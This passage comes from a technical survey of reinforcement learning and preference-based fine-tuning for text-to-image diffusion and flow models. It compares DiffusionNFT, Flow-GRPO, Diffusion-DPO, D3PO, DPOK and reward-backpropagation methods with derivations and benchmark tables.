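Without the second term of the loss, which uses the bad images, rewards collapsed almost immediately. Zheng and colleagues contrast this with language models, for which training only on good answers remains a strong baseline. The copy also has to change slowly. When it took on the new weights after every round, training started fast and then became unstable, though updating it very slowly delayed progress. ODE samplers gave better results than SDE samplers, especially with PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise.

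Zheng and colleagues report that the method was between 3 and 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO on four tasks. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. They also trained a single model on five rewards in stages. That model scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on legible text and 23.80 on PickScore, which roughly matched or beat the separate Flow-GRPO models for each task.

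The starting score of 0.24 is lower than the 0.63 that Flow-GRPO reports for the same model because Zheng and colleagues left out classifier-free guidance in both training and testing. Guidance also raises the original model's score for legible text from 0.12 to 0.59. The rise from 0.24 therefore includes the benefit that guidance would have provided anyway. Compared with how people normally use the model, the improvement is from 0.63 to 0.98. Leaving out guidance also halves the number of network evaluations the trained model needs.

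### Which part of the method matters?

DiffusionNFT differs from Flow-GRPO in its loss, sampler and use of guidance, so a direct comparison can't show which change made it faster. In their ICML paper *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the loss, the probability estimate and the sampler separately. They also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 48 prompts per round and 24 images per prompt.

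They compared GRPO with three simpler losses. EPG is a plain policy gradient with a KL penalty. It subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it has no clipping. PEPG adds a second KL penalty, for moving away from the previous round's model. PAR fits the log of the importance ratio to the advantage by least squares. If the probabilities were exact, all three would have the tilted distribution as their optimum. PEPG and PAR would approach it gradually, with each round mixing the target and the previous model $p_k$:

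$$p_{k+1} \propto \Big(p_{\mathrm{ref}}\; e^{r/\beta}\Big)^{\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}}\; p_k^{\frac{1}{1+\eta}}.$$

Here $\eta$ sets how far each round moves. The table shows results after training on GenEval. The PickScore column, measured on different prompts, shows whether general image quality suffered.

| Loss | Probability estimate | Sampler in training | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
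| EPG | Trajectory | SDE | 0.92 | 21.39 |
| EPG | Trajectory | SDE with guidance | 0.95 | 22.48 |
| EPG | ELBO | SDE | 0.90 | 22.00 |
| EPG | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.77 |
| PEPG | ELBO | SDE | 0.96 | 23.25 |
| PEPG | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.85 |
| PAR | ELBO | SDE | 0.94 | 22.79 |
| PAR | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.97 |
| GRPO | ELBO | ODE | 0.94 | 22.45 |

With the ELBO and an ODE sampler, training with each of the four losses ended between 0.94 and 0.96, so GRPO's clipping and division by the standard deviation had no visible benefit. PEPG and PAR gave nearly the same results in three repeated runs each. With the SDE sampler, the results ranged from 0.90 to 0.96, but PEPG made two updates per round there while the others made one.

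Choi and colleagues conclude that the ELBO estimate matters more than the loss or the sampler. Training speed supports this conclusion, but the final scores do not. In the closest comparison, EPG with an SDE sampler and no guidance, the ELBO version scored slightly lower on GenEval than the trajectory version, and it was the only configuration that needed a limit on gradient size to remain stable.

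PEPG with the ELBO and an ODE sampler reached a GenEval score of 0.95 after 90 GPU-hours, or about 11 hours on eight H100 processors. PAR took 102 GPU-hours and Flow-GRPO took 423, which makes PEPG about 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. PEPG was also twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT, which implies that DiffusionNFT was only about 2.3 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. That ratio is lower than Zheng and colleagues reported for any task. EPG with the trajectory estimate used about 750 GPU-hours and ended at 0.93, short of the target.

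When Choi and colleagues combined the ELBO with an SDE sampler, their method was only 1.24 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. Most of the saving in GPU-hours appeared only with the ODE sampler, which needed 10 steps per image instead of 40. The ELBO mainly reduced the number of images. GenEval runs with the ELBO lasted 360 rounds, compared with 4,100 for Flow-GRPO at the same number of prompts per round, and training took about the same number of prompts with either sampler. It is hard to tell whether the ELBO or the ODE sampler contributed more, because the ODE sampler works only with the ELBO.

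Training with the ELBO takes fewer images, probably because it moves the network towards or away from the finished image itself. The trajectory estimate instead reinforces the noise drawn at each step, which is mostly irrelevant.

It is less clear whether the improvement comes from a more accurate probability. The standard derivation of the bound gives the weight $w(t) = (1-t)/t$, which is 9 at $t = 0.1$ and 0.11 at $t = 0.9$. Both versions with this weighting performed poorly, while the four versions with constant or self-adjusting weights trained well. Zheng and colleagues also found that training collapsed when they emphasised the low noise levels near the finished image. Averaging the ELBO over all time steps, which should make it more accurate, did no better than using a single step. An older ELBO-based method, AWM, reached only 0.89 when Choi and colleagues tested it, but they ran it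 without its usual guidance.

The improvements extended to object classes that were absent from training, where PEPG scored 0.93, compared with 0.90 for Flow-GRPO. On FLUX.1-dev, PEPG raised GenEval from 0.66 to 0.93. Scores from the other image-quality models mostly held up or improved. Choi and colleagues report no reward hacking, but they didn't measure whether the images became less varied.

They also use the original model's score without guidance, 0.24, as the starting score. However, their appendix describes testing all methods on GenEval with guidance at a strength of 4.5. If the final scores include guidance, the matching starting score is 0.63, and the reported rise from 0.24 to 0.95 exaggerates the effect of training. The GPU-hour comparison doesn't depend on the starting score.

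### Deriving DPO for images

The DPO loss contains $\log\,(p_\theta(x_0|c)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0|c))$ for both the preferred and the rejected image, so it also requires the probability that a diffusion model cannot compute. Wallace and colleagues introduced the usual solution, Diffusion-DPO, whose derivation has four main steps.

First, it replaces finished images with whole trajectories. As Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, explain, the KL penalty then applies to trajectories, and this penalty is an upper bound on the one for images. The loss becomes

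$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x_{1:T}\sim p_\theta(\cdot|x_0)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{0:T})} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{0:T})}\right]\right).$$

The inner average is over the trajectories that could have led to each image. The formulas here omit the prompt. Each log-ratio splits exactly into a sum over $T$ steps because both models start from the same noise distribution.

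Second, it needs those trajectories. The training data contain only finished images, often from other generators, and *Inversion-DPO* (2025) points out that sampling the model's own path to a given image is intractable. Diffusion-DPO adds noise to the image instead, replacing $p_\theta(x_{1:T}|x_0)$ with $q(x_{1:T}|x_0)$. These distributions match only if the model reverses the noising process perfectly. Because the approximation can err in either direction, the final loss may be higher or lower than the one it replaces.

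Third, it moves the average over steps and noisy images outside the function $-\log\sigma$. This function is convex, so the result is an upper bound by Jensen's inequality, as *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) shows in the same derivation. Each training example then needs only one randomly chosen step instead of all $T$.

Finally, the remaining average over $x_{t-1}$ turns the log-ratios into KL divergences between Gaussians, which reduce to squared errors. Write $e^w_\theta = \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t,c)\|^2$ for the model's error on the preferred image, and similarly for the rejected image and the original model. The loss is

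$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta'\,\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\mathrm{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big).$$

The exact formula weights each noise level differently, but *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) notes that implementations often use a constant weight. The constant $\beta'$ absorbs this weight and the number of steps. Inserting the ELBO estimate into the ordinary DPO loss and then applying Jensen's inequality gives the same formula.

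Suppose the original model's error is 0.10 on both images and $\beta' = 20$. Training lowers the error on the preferred image to 0.08 and raises the error on the rejected one to 0.13. The difference in brackets is −0.05, so the model's implied probability of the correct preference rises from 50% to 73%.

### Using the model's own trajectory

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, introduced a method called D3PO that keeps the real trajectories. The model makes two images for a prompt, a person picks one, and training applies the DPO loss separately at each step:

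$$-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}|x^w_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}|x^w_t,c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}|x^l_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}|x^l_t,c)}\right).$$

Treating the steps separately saves memory. Yang and colleagues estimate that each intermediate image takes about 6 GB during training, so updating the model on a whole trajectory of 20 to 50 steps would take more than 100 GB.

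D3PO doesn't have to estimate the steps that produced an image, but it needs stored trajectories, an SDE sampler and new comparisons of the model's own images. Diffusion-DPO can use any existing collection of image pairs. D3PO also assumes that a preference for the finished image applies to every step that led to it. Liu and colleagues' survey of alignment methods lists this assumption as a limitation of Diffusion-DPO as well.

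The theory behind D3PO replaces the total reward of a trajectory with its expected value, the Q-function. If the total reward is normally distributed around this value with variance $s^2$, the error in the predicted preference is less than

$$\frac{(\xi^2+1)\,(e^{s^2}-1)}{16\,\xi\,\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\xi$ is the exponential of the range of Q-values. With a range of 1, a variance of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives 0.20. The error could therefore be as large as the difference between a 60% and an 80% preference.

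Another gap in the derivation is that its formula for the optimal policy leaves out the normalising constant. In DPO for text, this constant cancels, but in D3PO it would depend on the current noisy image as well as the prompt. The two trajectories pass through different noisy images, so their constants generally don't cancel.

In experiments where a measurable objective such as file size stood in for human choices, D3PO did about as well as methods that used that objective directly as a reward. Yang and colleagues also used human feedback to reduce deformed hands and bodies.

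### How much do preference pairs help?

Li and colleagues compared several methods on Pick-a-Pic V2, a dataset with about 851,000 usable pairs for 59,000 prompts. The table lists PickScore first, multiplied by 100 to match the scale above, and then ImageReward, on test prompts from the same dataset. "Imitation" means ordinary training on the preferred images only.

| Model | Original | Imitation | Diffusion-DPO |
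|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.66 / −0.15 | 21.24 / 0.50 | 21.06 / 0.08 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 22.03 / 0.51 | 22.24 / 0.58 | 22.56 / 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 22.23 / 0.98 | not tested | 22.81 / 1.22 |

Diffusion-DPO improved all three models, but on Stable Diffusion 1.5, simply imitating the preferred images worked better. This is probably because the images came from an early version of Stable Diffusion XL and a fine-tuned version of 1.5, so nearly any preferred image was a good example for the original 1.5. The stronger XL model probably had less to gain from imitation and more from comparing preferred images with rejected ones. PickScore may overstate the gains because it was also trained on Pick-a-Pic data.

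### Both images can get worse

The Diffusion-DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error. In the earlier example, suppose the error on the preferred image rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and the error on the rejected image rises to 0.20. The difference is now −0.08, and the implied preference is 83%. The loss is lower than before, even though the model has become worse at producing the image people liked.

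Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, found this pattern when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gap between the two errors widened as intended, but both errors rose. With longer training, the scores levelled off or fell, and the images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts. Language models trained with DPO can have a similar problem. Fu and colleagues tested DPOP, a remedy designed for language models, and found that it helped less than their own method.

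DiffusionNFT also pushes the model away from bad images, but only by a limited amount. In the pixel example, its loss was lowest at −0.8 and would have risen again if the model had moved further away. Diffusion-DPO has no such limit, because a larger error on the rejected image always lowers its loss.

Fu and colleagues' method, Diffusion-SDPO, reduces the influence of the rejected image when it would harm the preferred one. Let $g^w$ and $g^l$ be the gradients of the two errors and $\lambda$ the weight on the rejected image. A small update with learning rate $\eta$ changes the error on the preferred image by approximately

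$$-\eta\,\big(\|g^w\|^2 - \lambda\; g^w\!\cdot g^l\big).$$

If $g^w \cdot g^l$ is zero or negative, the error doesn't rise for any $\lambda$. Otherwise, $\lambda$ has to stay below $\|g^w\|^2/(g^w\!\cdot g^l)$. The method multiplies this limit by $1-\mu$ as a safety margin and caps $\lambda$ at 1. Computing the gradients for all the network's weights would lengthen a training step from 183 to 314 seconds, so Fu and colleagues use gradients with respect to the network's output, and a step then takes 184 seconds. With these gradients, the guarantee that the error won't rise is only approximate, and the safety margin has to cover the inaccuracy.

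On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a different set of prompts, adding the safeguard to Diffusion-DPO raised PickScore from 21.31 to 21.74 and ImageReward from 0.17 to 0.62. Imitation, which ignores the rejected images, did about as well, scoring 21.68 and 0.66. This is less surprising given that the setting $\mu = 0.9$ leaves the rejected image with a tenth of its usual weight when both gradients are identical.

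The results for Stable Diffusion XL are stronger evidence for keeping the rejected images. Imitation lowered PickScore from 22.90 to 22.28, Diffusion-DPO left it nearly unchanged at 22.88, and the safeguard raised it to 23.08.

### Covering all preferred images or concentrating on some

Li and colleagues object to the KL divergence that Diffusion-DPO minimises. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, it is the forward KL, from the ideal distribution to the model. Forward KL heavily penalises a model for missing anything in the target, so a model that can't match the target exactly spreads out to cover the less desirable space between good images too. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty instead minimises the reverse KL, which mainly penalises the model for producing images that the target makes unlikely.

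Their alternative, DMPO, uses the reverse direction. With $s$ as the model's implied probability of the correct preference, it minimises

$$s\,\log\frac{s}{1-\alpha} + (1-s)\,\log\frac{1-s}{\alpha}.$$

The loss is lowest at $s = 1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the model should give the better image a 99% probability of being preferred, and a higher probability raises the loss. DMPO therefore also limits how far it pushes the two errors apart, although it doesn't prevent both from rising.

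In a two-dimensional test, the preferred points formed two clusters, with 60% in one and 40% in the other. DMPO concentrated on the larger cluster, while Diffusion-DPO spread its points more evenly. Li and colleagues consider DMPO's result better aligned, but if the smaller cluster represented a minority's taste, DMPO would neglect it.

On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, DMPO had a higher PickScore than Diffusion-DPO on all three models: 21.65 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 22.64 on XL and 22.94 on 3.5 Medium. People also preferred its images in a 100-prompt study of the 1.5 model. Fu and colleagues couldn't reproduce the PickScore advantage on 1.5. Their implementation, written before official code was available, tied with Diffusion-DPO at 21.31, although its ImageReward was higher (0.32 against 0.17). They used a learning rate of $10^{-8}$ instead of $10^{-5}$, which may account for the difference. During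 their run, the error on the preferred images drifted upwards, as it had with Diffusion-DPO. Adding the safeguard raised DMPO's PickScore to 21.82 and its ImageReward to 0.71, the best scores in their comparison for that model and slightly better than imitation.

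## Does the penalty for drifting from the original model work as it does for text?

For text, the exact optimum of training with a KL penalty is the tilted distribution. For images, developers usually apply the penalty at every denoising step and add up the results, which generally leads to a different optimum. This is because the sampler draws the starting noise from a fixed distribution, so training can only affect the denoising steps that follow.

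### From one penalty to a sum

A language model's KL for a whole answer splits exactly into a sum over tokens, because only one path leads to each text. Charging for the answer and charging for every token therefore come to the same thing. Many paths lead to an image. Fan, Watkins and colleagues, in *DPOK*, wanted to charge only for changes in the distribution of finished images, but this requires the probability that nobody can compute. They proved that if both models start from the same noise distribution,

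$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0|c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0|c)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\big)\Big],$$

with $t$ counting whole steps. DPOK uses the right-hand side as its penalty. It equals the KL between whole trajectories, and each term is the simple Gaussian formula given earlier. The penalty is larger than the one Fan and colleagues wanted because it also charges a model for reaching the same images by different routes.

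DPOK also simplifies the gradient to save computation. It leaves out the part that accounts for how an early step can lead to noisy images at which later steps incur a larger penalty. Flow-GRPO's loss, which subtracts each step's KL as a separate term, leaves this part out too.

### Training tilts each starting point separately

With time running from 1 to 0 again, let $x_1$ be the starting noise. If training could change the distribution of $x_1$ too, the penalty on trajectories would do no harm. The best model would multiply the original probability of every trajectory by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and adding up the trajectories that end in each image would give the tilted distribution. With a fixed start, the best model can only do this for each starting point separately:

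$$p^*(x_0|x_1,c) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0|x_1,c)\;e^{r(c,x_0)/\beta}}{Z(x_1,c)}, \qquad Z(x_1,c) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r(c,x_0)/\beta}\,\big|\,x_1\big].$$

Averaging over the starting noise gives the distribution of finished images:

$$p^*(x_0|c) = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0|c)\;e^{r(c,x_0)/\beta}\;\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[\frac{1}{Z(x_1,c)}\,\middle|\,x_0\right].$$

In the tilted distribution, the last factor would be the same for every image. Here it is smaller for images whose starting noise tends to lead to high rewards anyway, so good images gain less probability than they should. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) calls this the initial value function bias, because $\log Z(x_1,c)$ measures how valuable a starting point is. The paper points out that language models avoid the problem because they have no starting noise.

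Suppose that a model makes only two images, A and B, with equal probability. Their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The tilted distribution gives A a probability of $e/(e+1)$, or 73.1%. What training achieves depends on how strongly the starting noise determines the image:

| Influence of the starting noise | Probability of A after training |
|---|---|
| It fixes the image | 50% |
| It favours one image 90 to 10 | 59.6% |
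| It has no influence | 73.1% |

In the middle case, half of the starting points favour A, and training raises A's probability there from 90% to $0.9e/(0.9e+0.1)$, or 96.1%. At the other half, it rises from 10% to $0.1e/(0.1e+0.9)$, or 23.2%. A's average probability after training is therefore 59.6%. In the first case, the penalty for any change of image would be infinite, so training has no effect.

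A weaker penalty can hide the bias. In the middle case, setting $\beta \approx 0.48$ would bring A to 73.1%. But no value of $\beta$ helps if the noise completely determines the image, and with more than two images, a single value generally can't correct all the proportions.

Judging by the same numbers, DPOK's simplified gradient seems to do less damage than the fixed start. If a trainable 50-50 step replaced the starting noise in the middle case, the full gradient would bring A to 73.1% and the simplified gradient would bring it to 72.4%.

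### Noise that erases the start

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias by making the finished image independent of the starting noise. $Z(x_1,c)$ then has the same value for every starting point, and what remains is the tilted distribution. They call such a sampler memoryless. For a flow model with the straight-line mixture used here, the memoryless noise schedule is

$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{2t}{1-t}}.$$

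It is infinite at pure noise and falls to zero at the finished image.

*Weighted Adjoint Matching* (Beyler and Bach, 2026) explains why this works. Every SDE sampler for a flow model produces the right distribution of noisy images at each time $t$, but with this schedule the trajectories also match those of the noising process run backwards. Fully noising an image removes all information about it, so when the process runs in reverse, the starting noise carries no information about the final image.

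The standard sampler for older diffusion models has this property, at least with very small steps and a noise schedule that ends in pure noise. DPOK used that sampler, so its starting noise should cause little bias. The problem mainly affects flow models and deterministic samplers.

The memoryless schedule also lets users go back to the ODE after training. At the optimum, the trajectories that lead to a given image are the same as in the original model, so they still match the noising process. The trained network therefore predicts the same velocity as one trained by imitation on images from the tilted distribution, and any sampler can use it. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that no other schedule guarantees this. In a one-dimensional test, training with constant noise produced biased distributions, while the memoryless schedule reproduced the tilted one.

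### Why ten steps are too few

Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, is memoryless when $a = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Liu and colleagues used $a = 0.7$, which gives about half the noise amplitude of the memoryless schedule and a quarter of the variance ($0.49/2 \approx 0.25$).

In theory, even this much noise makes the final image independent of the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues derived a general condition for independence that allows other schedules. For Flow-GRPO's schedule, it requires $\delta^{a^2/2}$ to approach zero as $\delta$, the distance from $t=1$, does, which holds for any positive $a$. The guarantee for the ODE still needs $a = \sqrt{2}$. But the independence result depends on infinitely small steps and infinite noise at the start. Wu and colleagues note that the Flow-GRPO implementation adjusts the noise scale at the end of the schedule and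 can cap the noise it adds. According to *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026), Flow-GRPO uses a fixed maximum in the early steps.

We can estimate the remaining bias for a single normally distributed value. The estimate assumes ten equal steps, a perfect network, and a first step that uses the noise level for $t = 0.9$. With $a = 0.7$, the first step keeps 68% of the starting noise. The starting noise then explains 9% of the finished value's variance if that variance is 1, and 28% if it is 25. Features with a large variance tend to be coarse ones, such as layout, which form early and so preserve more of the starting noise.

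Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, worked out what such a share does to the result. Let the data have variance $s^2$, let the reward be $-(x-m)^2$, and let $\psi$ be the share of the variance that the starting noise explains. The optimum then moves the average towards the target $m$ by the fraction

$$\frac{2s^2(1-\psi)}{\beta + 2s^2(1-\psi)}.$$

The tilted distribution has $\psi = 0$, so the bias changes the average as much as multiplying $\beta$ by $1/(1-\psi)$ would. This makes the penalty 10% stronger for the value with variance 1 and 39% stronger for the one with variance 25. The finished values also vary slightly more than they should. A uniformly stronger penalty would hardly matter, because Liu and colleagues already adjust $\beta$ to keep the divergence small. The uneven effect is harder to correct by adjusting $\beta$, because it holds coarse features closer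 to the original model than fine ones.

Raising $a$ to $\sqrt{2}$ would remove this bias but damage the images. In the same ten-step example, the first step would discard all the starting noise and add fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1.34, but the network is trained for a total of 0.9 at that point. With $a = 0.7$, the total would be only 0.95. At $t = 0.9$, the memoryless schedule needs steps about 3.3 times shorter to keep the excess noise as low as Flow-GRPO's, so each training image would take more than 30 steps instead of 10.

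Dandapanthula and Boffi write that practitioners use other schedules because the memoryless one is numerically unstable near pure noise. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) uses $\sigma_t = \eta t\sqrt{1-t}$, which, unlike the memoryless schedule, falls to zero at pure noise, because disturbances there have the largest effect on the finished image. Together with a sampler that adds no excess noise, this schedule gives cleaner training images, but it also preserves more of the starting noise's influence and therefore more of the bias.

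### Learning where to start

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a different remedy in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*. They train the distribution of the starting noise as well. The best distribution multiplies the original probability of each starting point by $Z(x_1,c)$. In the 90-to-10 example, $Z$ is 2.55 for starting points that favour A and 1.17 for the others. The sampler should therefore draw starting points that favour A 68.5% of the time, which makes A's overall probability exactly 73.1%.

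Uehara and colleagues proved that this gives the tilted distribution in general. The trained model also reaches each image by the same distribution of routes as the original, so DPOK's upper bound becomes an equality. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats the problem more rigorously. It first solves the problem for a fixed start, then finds the best distribution of starts, and also extends the theory to penalties other than KL.

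The drawback is that the starting distribution is no longer a simple Gaussian. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that the method only shifts the problem to sampling the starting noise, which requires a second generative model. Users would have to run that model for every image, whereas the memoryless schedule is needed only during training. Uehara and colleagues also say their method is unsuitable for models that use only an ODE.

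### Keeping the link between noise and image

A memoryless sampler makes the final image independent of the starting noise, so it loses any useful pairing between them. *Efficient Generative Modeling beyond Memoryless Diffusion via Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2026) raises this objection and builds on a method that corrects the bias without requiring independence. The method changes the cost function at the end of the trajectory to cancel the effect of the starting point, but this correction must also be learned during training.

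Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, keep the ODE. Without noise, the KL between trajectories is infinite as soon as the model changes, so they penalize the size of the change in velocity instead. Each starting point still leads to a single image, but training can change its path, so in the two-image example some starting points could switch from B to A. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not exactly the tilted distribution, but their method avoids the extreme noise at the start, and they report much faster convergence.

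*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) still uses the memoryless schedule to train several image generators, because the schedule gives the right distribution of finished images and leaves the choice of sampler open.

### Is the tilted distribution the right target?

Beyler and Bach question the target itself. In their example, the data form two equally likely clusters on a horizontal axis, one narrow and one wide, and the reward is higher for points closer to the axis. The reward has no preference between the centres of the clusters. But the wide cluster has more points far from the axis, so it loses weight in the tilted distribution. With standard deviations of 1 and 3 and $\beta = 1$, the narrow cluster's share is

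$$\frac{\sqrt{10/2}}{1+\sqrt{10/2}} \approx 69\%,$$

however far apart the clusters are. A model could have earned the same kind of improvement by moving points within each cluster and keeping the split at 50-50.

The usual penalty does little to prevent such shifts, because it penalizes early changes only lightly. With the memoryless schedule or Flow-GRPO's, the penalty for a given change in velocity is proportional to $(1-t)/t$, so it is 81 times as high at $t = 0.1$, near the end of sampling, as at $t = 0.9$, near the start. A small change near the start, when the layout is still undecided, can move an image from one cluster to the other.

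Beyler and Bach therefore multiply the penalty by a weight that is high early and low late. The model can still refine details, but it mostly keeps the original mix of coarse features. They tested this on Gaussian mixtures and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a reward for brightness. Ordinary tilting favours eights, which are brighter on average. The weighted penalty kept the digits better balanced at a given reward. They didn't test it on a text-to-image model.

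In the two-image example, leaving A at 50% is a failure if B doesn't match the prompt. But if A and B show two breeds of dog and the prompt specifies only a dog, 50% may be preferable to 73.1%, because a slightly higher reward for one breed is a poor reason to show it more often.

### The penalty in DPOK's experiments

Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward, using 20,000 generated images for each of four prompts. Eight people preferred the results to those of supervised training on reward-weighted images, for both fidelity to the prompt and image quality.

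Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models with and without the penalty on the prompt "A green colored rabbit". Some images from the model trained without it had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes, while the model trained with it scored well on both ImageReward and a separate aesthetic score. In supervised training, a similar penalty improved the aesthetic score but usually lowered ImageReward. They attribute the difference to the images used to calculate the penalty, which are the model's newest images in reinforcement learning but a fixed set in supervised training. The evidence is 50 images per model for a single prompt.

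The penalty doesn't preserve all of the original model's behavior. For the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. DPOK training made it draw flowers, and the ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Training on 183 varied prompts raised the average score from 0.13 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score barely changed (from 5.31 to 5.35). Fan and colleagues don't report a run on those prompts without the penalty, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed.

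DDPO beat DPOK on the four single prompts without a KL penalty, on both ImageReward and the aesthetic score. Other differences between the methods could explain this lead, so it doesn't mean that the penalty held DPOK back. Black and colleagues used a learning rate 30 times as high and normalised rewards for each prompt. Fan and colleagues found that a learned baseline, which also makes the gradient less noisy, raised DPOK's ImageReward on "A dog on the moon" from 0.86 to 1.51.

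Black and colleagues saw the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park" fall before training reached 25,000 images, a sign that the model had begun to exploit ImageReward. They took the sample images for their main experiments from the last version of each model before it visibly deteriorated. They cite a finding that a KL penalty may have no more effect than stopping training early.

Scores alone don't measure how far a model has drifted. *Reward-Directed Score-Based Diffusion Models via q-Learning* (2024) measured the drift directly in a small test that started from a good pretrained model. DDPO's samples were far from the data distribution by the end, while DPOK's stayed close to it with an average reward of 0.80.

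## Can the reward's gradient be passed straight back through the image?

Policy gradients learn from one score per image. If the reward model is a neural network, we can also compute the gradient of that score, $\nabla r(c,x_0)$, which measures how fast the score changes with each value in the image. The finished image is a differentiable function of the generator's weights, so the chain rule can carry this gradient back through the sampler to the weights. This doesn't work for language models, because gradients can't pass through the choice of a discrete token.

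The reward's gradient can pass back through the sampling steps even when they add noise. Once the sampler has drawn the noise $\xi$, the next image is $\mu_\theta + \sigma_t\xi$, which changes smoothly with $\mu_\theta$. The gradient can also pass back through an ODE sampler, so flow models don't need an SDE for this kind of training.

### One score or 16,384 slopes

For a latent image in Stable Diffusion v1, the score is one number and the gradient is 16,384 numbers. A policy gradient multiplies each noise array by its score minus the average score, then adds up the results. If the score depends linearly on the output of one denoising step, a single noise draw usually gives a direction between 89 and 90 degrees from the true gradient. Averaging about 16,000 draws would bring the direction within 45 degrees, while backpropagation would find the exact direction from one image. The gap is smaller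 in real training, because all prompts and steps share the same weights and training only needs a useful direction for those weights.

However, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and small changes to a picture of three giraffes may not steadily raise the reward on the way to a picture of four. A policy gradient can still reinforce a picture of four whenever the model happens to generate one.

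### Getting the gradient through the sampler

With an ODE sampler that takes steps of length $\Delta t$, the gradient for the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta r = -\Delta t \sum_t \left(\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_t)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} g_{t-\Delta t}, \qquad g_t = \left(I - \Delta t\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_t)}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} g_{t-\Delta t}.$$

The calculation starts from $g_0 = \nabla r(c,x_0)$. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* calls each $g_t$ a "gradient image", an array with the same format as the noisy image.

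*Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with this calculation. Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal activations for every step, which takes too much memory. The gradient can also grow or shrink exponentially on its way back, because the factors in brackets multiply. If each factor multiplied the gradient's size by 1.2, fifty of them would multiply it by about 9,100.

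Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, avoided both problems by passing the gradient back through only one step. At each of 40 denoising steps, they predicted the finished image directly from the noisy one and scored the prediction with ImageReward, the reward model they had trained. All the scores were low before step 15, and they reliably separated good images from bad ones only after step 30. Their method for improving a generator, ReFL, therefore runs the sampler without gradients to a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the finished image in a single step, and passes the reward's gradient back through that step. It also keeps some of the original training loss to limit overfitting.

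*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) showed that the gradient can also pass through all 50 steps. Its method, DRaFT, saves memory with gradient checkpointing and low-rank adapters (LoRA). Checkpointing stores only the noisy image at the start of each step and recomputes the activations during the backward pass. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction $BA$, so a layer computes $Wx + BAx$, where $A$ and $B$ have far fewer entries than $W$.

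The full gradient turned out to be worse for training than a truncated one. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 and varied how many of the last steps carried the gradient:

| Steps carrying the gradient | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.270 |
| 50 | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |
| 1, averaged over extra noise draws (DRaFT-LV) | 0.354 |
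| ReFL | 0.343 |

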